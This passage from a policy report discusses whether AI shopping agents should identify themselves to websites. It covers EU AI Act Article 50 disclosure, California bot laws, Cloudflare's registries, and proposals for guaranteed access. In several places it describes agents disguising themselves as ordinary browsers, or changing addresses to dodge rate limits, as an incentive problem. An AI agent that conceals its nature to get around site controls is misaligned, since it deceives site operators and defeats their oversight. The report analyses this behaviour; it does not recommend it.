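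For small developers, approval is likely to be a bigger burden than signing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fears that sites will admit only approved bots and charge them for access, which would exclude researchers, archivists and start-ups that cannot pay. It also warns that sites could use signatures to block competitors or dissidents. EFF accepts that bots can overload websites and calls protecting sites from overly aggressive ones a positive goal. Limiting the number of requests would address overload without requiring approval, although a program that keeps changing its address can get around the limits.

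Legal uncertainty also burdens small developers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act often comes up when EFF advises programmers, even those who only make tools that help others use websites. Perplexity could afford to fight Amazon through an appeal, but the hobbyist with the camera-lens agent would probably give up after the first legal letter.

People with disabilities could lose the most. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* warns that Amazon's legal theory could extend to screen readers, tools that change a page's colours or spacing, and pop-up blockers that make the web safer for people with photosensitive epilepsy. Amazon could reply that its complaint was about an agent that shops, and that none of these tools places orders. But someone who cannot use a mouse or read a crowded page may want an agent because it can place an order for her, and a shop that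 refuses every agent would prevent her from ordering that way.

It is hard to write an exemption for a disabled person who uses an agent. If she had to prove her disability, every shop her agent visited would learn about it. If shops had to take the agent's word, any agent could claim the exemption.

### Who decides which agents are acceptable?

Cloudflare serves so many websites that its lists can matter more than any single shop's decision. Tech Policy Press objects that the company updates its list of AI bots on its own authority while having business interests in AI. Its hypothetical example is a new crawler that competes with one of Cloudflare's partners and ends up on the block list.

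*Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a post on the Agent Community blog, accepts that signatures are "the right move" for making automated traffic accountable, but objects that the system makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". Search Engine Journal notes that Cloudflare's services increasingly host agents and connect OpenClaw to language models, while its other products help websites block agents.

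Cloudflare replies that registries, which anyone can publish, should foster an "open ecosystem of curators". It is also developing an open protocol called PACT with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. This would spread control more widely, though mostly among companies that are already large. Open registries help only if sites use them, and a shop owner who has never heard of a registry will probably keep the settings her filtering company recommends.

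### What does the law require in December 2026?

#### The European Union

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, an amendment in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. A later date, 2 December, applied only to the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market.

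The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people should design it to make this disclosure wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

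Communication purely between machines is outside the rule. For the kettle shop, that seems to mean:

| What the agent does | Must it disclose that it is AI? |
|---|---|
| Submits an order that only software processes | Probably not |
| Bargains with the shop's own AI agent, with no person involved | No |
| Asks an employee in a chat how long the cord is | Yes |
| Emails a complaint that an employee will probably read and answer | Yes |

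An agent could therefore comply with Article 50 and still look like Chrome to the shop's software. Conversely, a Web Bot Auth signature alone would not satisfy Article 50(1), because the Commission considers machine-readable marks insufficient if the person cannot perceive them. The guidelines do encourage agents to identify themselves verifiably where feasible, and suggest the EU's digital identity wallets as one method.

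The duty falls on the provider. Companies that sell agents to businesses may therefore have to change, since Staufer and colleagues found that these companies generally left disclosure to their customers. The duty also covers open-source AI systems, but a hobbyist who can edit the code can presumably remove the disclosure.

The guidelines also expect an agent to disclose whom it represents, which raises the question of whether people can use agents anonymously. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* would by default let an agent show that someone has authorised it without naming that person, which anonymous credentials could make possible. The agent would still need to give the person's name for some tasks, such as having a kettle delivered, but not to ask a clinic what a blood test costs.

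#### California and other rules

California's 2019 bot disclosure law is narrower. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), it forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable.

The law counts companies as persons, so it can cover deceiving a business. But an agent that buys a kettle at the listed price without identifying itself does not seem to deceive the shop about the content of any message. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so a shopper's own account may not count as a bot if she mostly uses it by hand.

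California's Assembly Bill 410 would have required bots to identify themselves at the start of a conversation and answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee held it back on 29 August 2025. The legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so supporters would apparently have to introduce a new bill. Even this version applied to communication with a "person", so it would not clearly have covered an agent that only fills in forms.

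Some laws do cover a program's dealings with a website. The American BOTS Act of 2016 forbids getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, but it does not require the buyer's software to identify itself. For now, the clearest identification requirements come from platforms' own terms, such as Amazon's.

### Could identification be conditional?

One compromise is to require identification only for risky actions. The kettle shop could let any visitor read its product pages, within a limit on requests, and require agents to identify themselves when they log in, pay or post a review. Price comparison and much research could continue anonymously, although researchers who create test accounts would still have to identify their agents. The shop could adopt this policy without waiting for a law or for other shops. But if it then refused every agent that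 identified itself at checkout, providers would still have a reason to hide their agents there.

Guaranteed access addresses that incentive. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes normally allowing an agent to do whatever its user may do on a platform, provided the agent identifies itself. Platforms could still restrict agents in proportion to the harm. The shop could limit how many kettles an agent reserves, for instance, but could not ban all agents just because one had cancelled two hundred orders. Bandara and colleagues would also have agents state their purpose, though this would be hard to check, and give them the same obligations as the people they represent. An agent could read a newspaper's paid articles only if its user had a subscription.

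In the invented example, a guarantee would raise the value of an identified visit to a previously hostile site from nothing to $1, so the provider would stop hiding. But the site could admit agents and then serve them badly. If slow pages or extra challenges made 40% of identified agents' purchases fail, an identified visit would be worth 60 cents, and the provider would again do better by hiding. The paper therefore recommends that platforms disclose their restrictions, since users cannot otherwise tell that a site is degrading their agent's service.

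Amazon seems unlikely to offer such a guarantee voluntarily while it earns so much from advertising, so a law would probably be necessary. The law would also have to deal with sites that depend on advertising and have no other income from an agent's visit. It could let those sites charge agents, but high fees could amount to a ban.

The remaining compromise is a neutral registry with a right of appeal. Cloudflare's format would let a university or a consumer group run one. To be fair to small developers, the operator would need to publish its criteria, give reasons for removing an agent, and have someone else hear appeals. It could suspend an agent immediately during an attack and hold the hearing afterwards. A slow hearing would be costly for a start-up that gets half its business from sites using the registry, because it would lose that business until a mistaken removal was reversed.

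Several competing registries would limit the power of each, but abusers would look for the most lenient one. Sites might then stop trusting that registry, which would hurt its honest members. A registry cannot make a site accept anyone, so on its own it would do little about Amazon's refusal. It would be more useful if agents were guaranteed access to sites. Sites could then treat removal from the registry as a valid reason to refuse an agent, and the developer would have somewhere to contest the removal.
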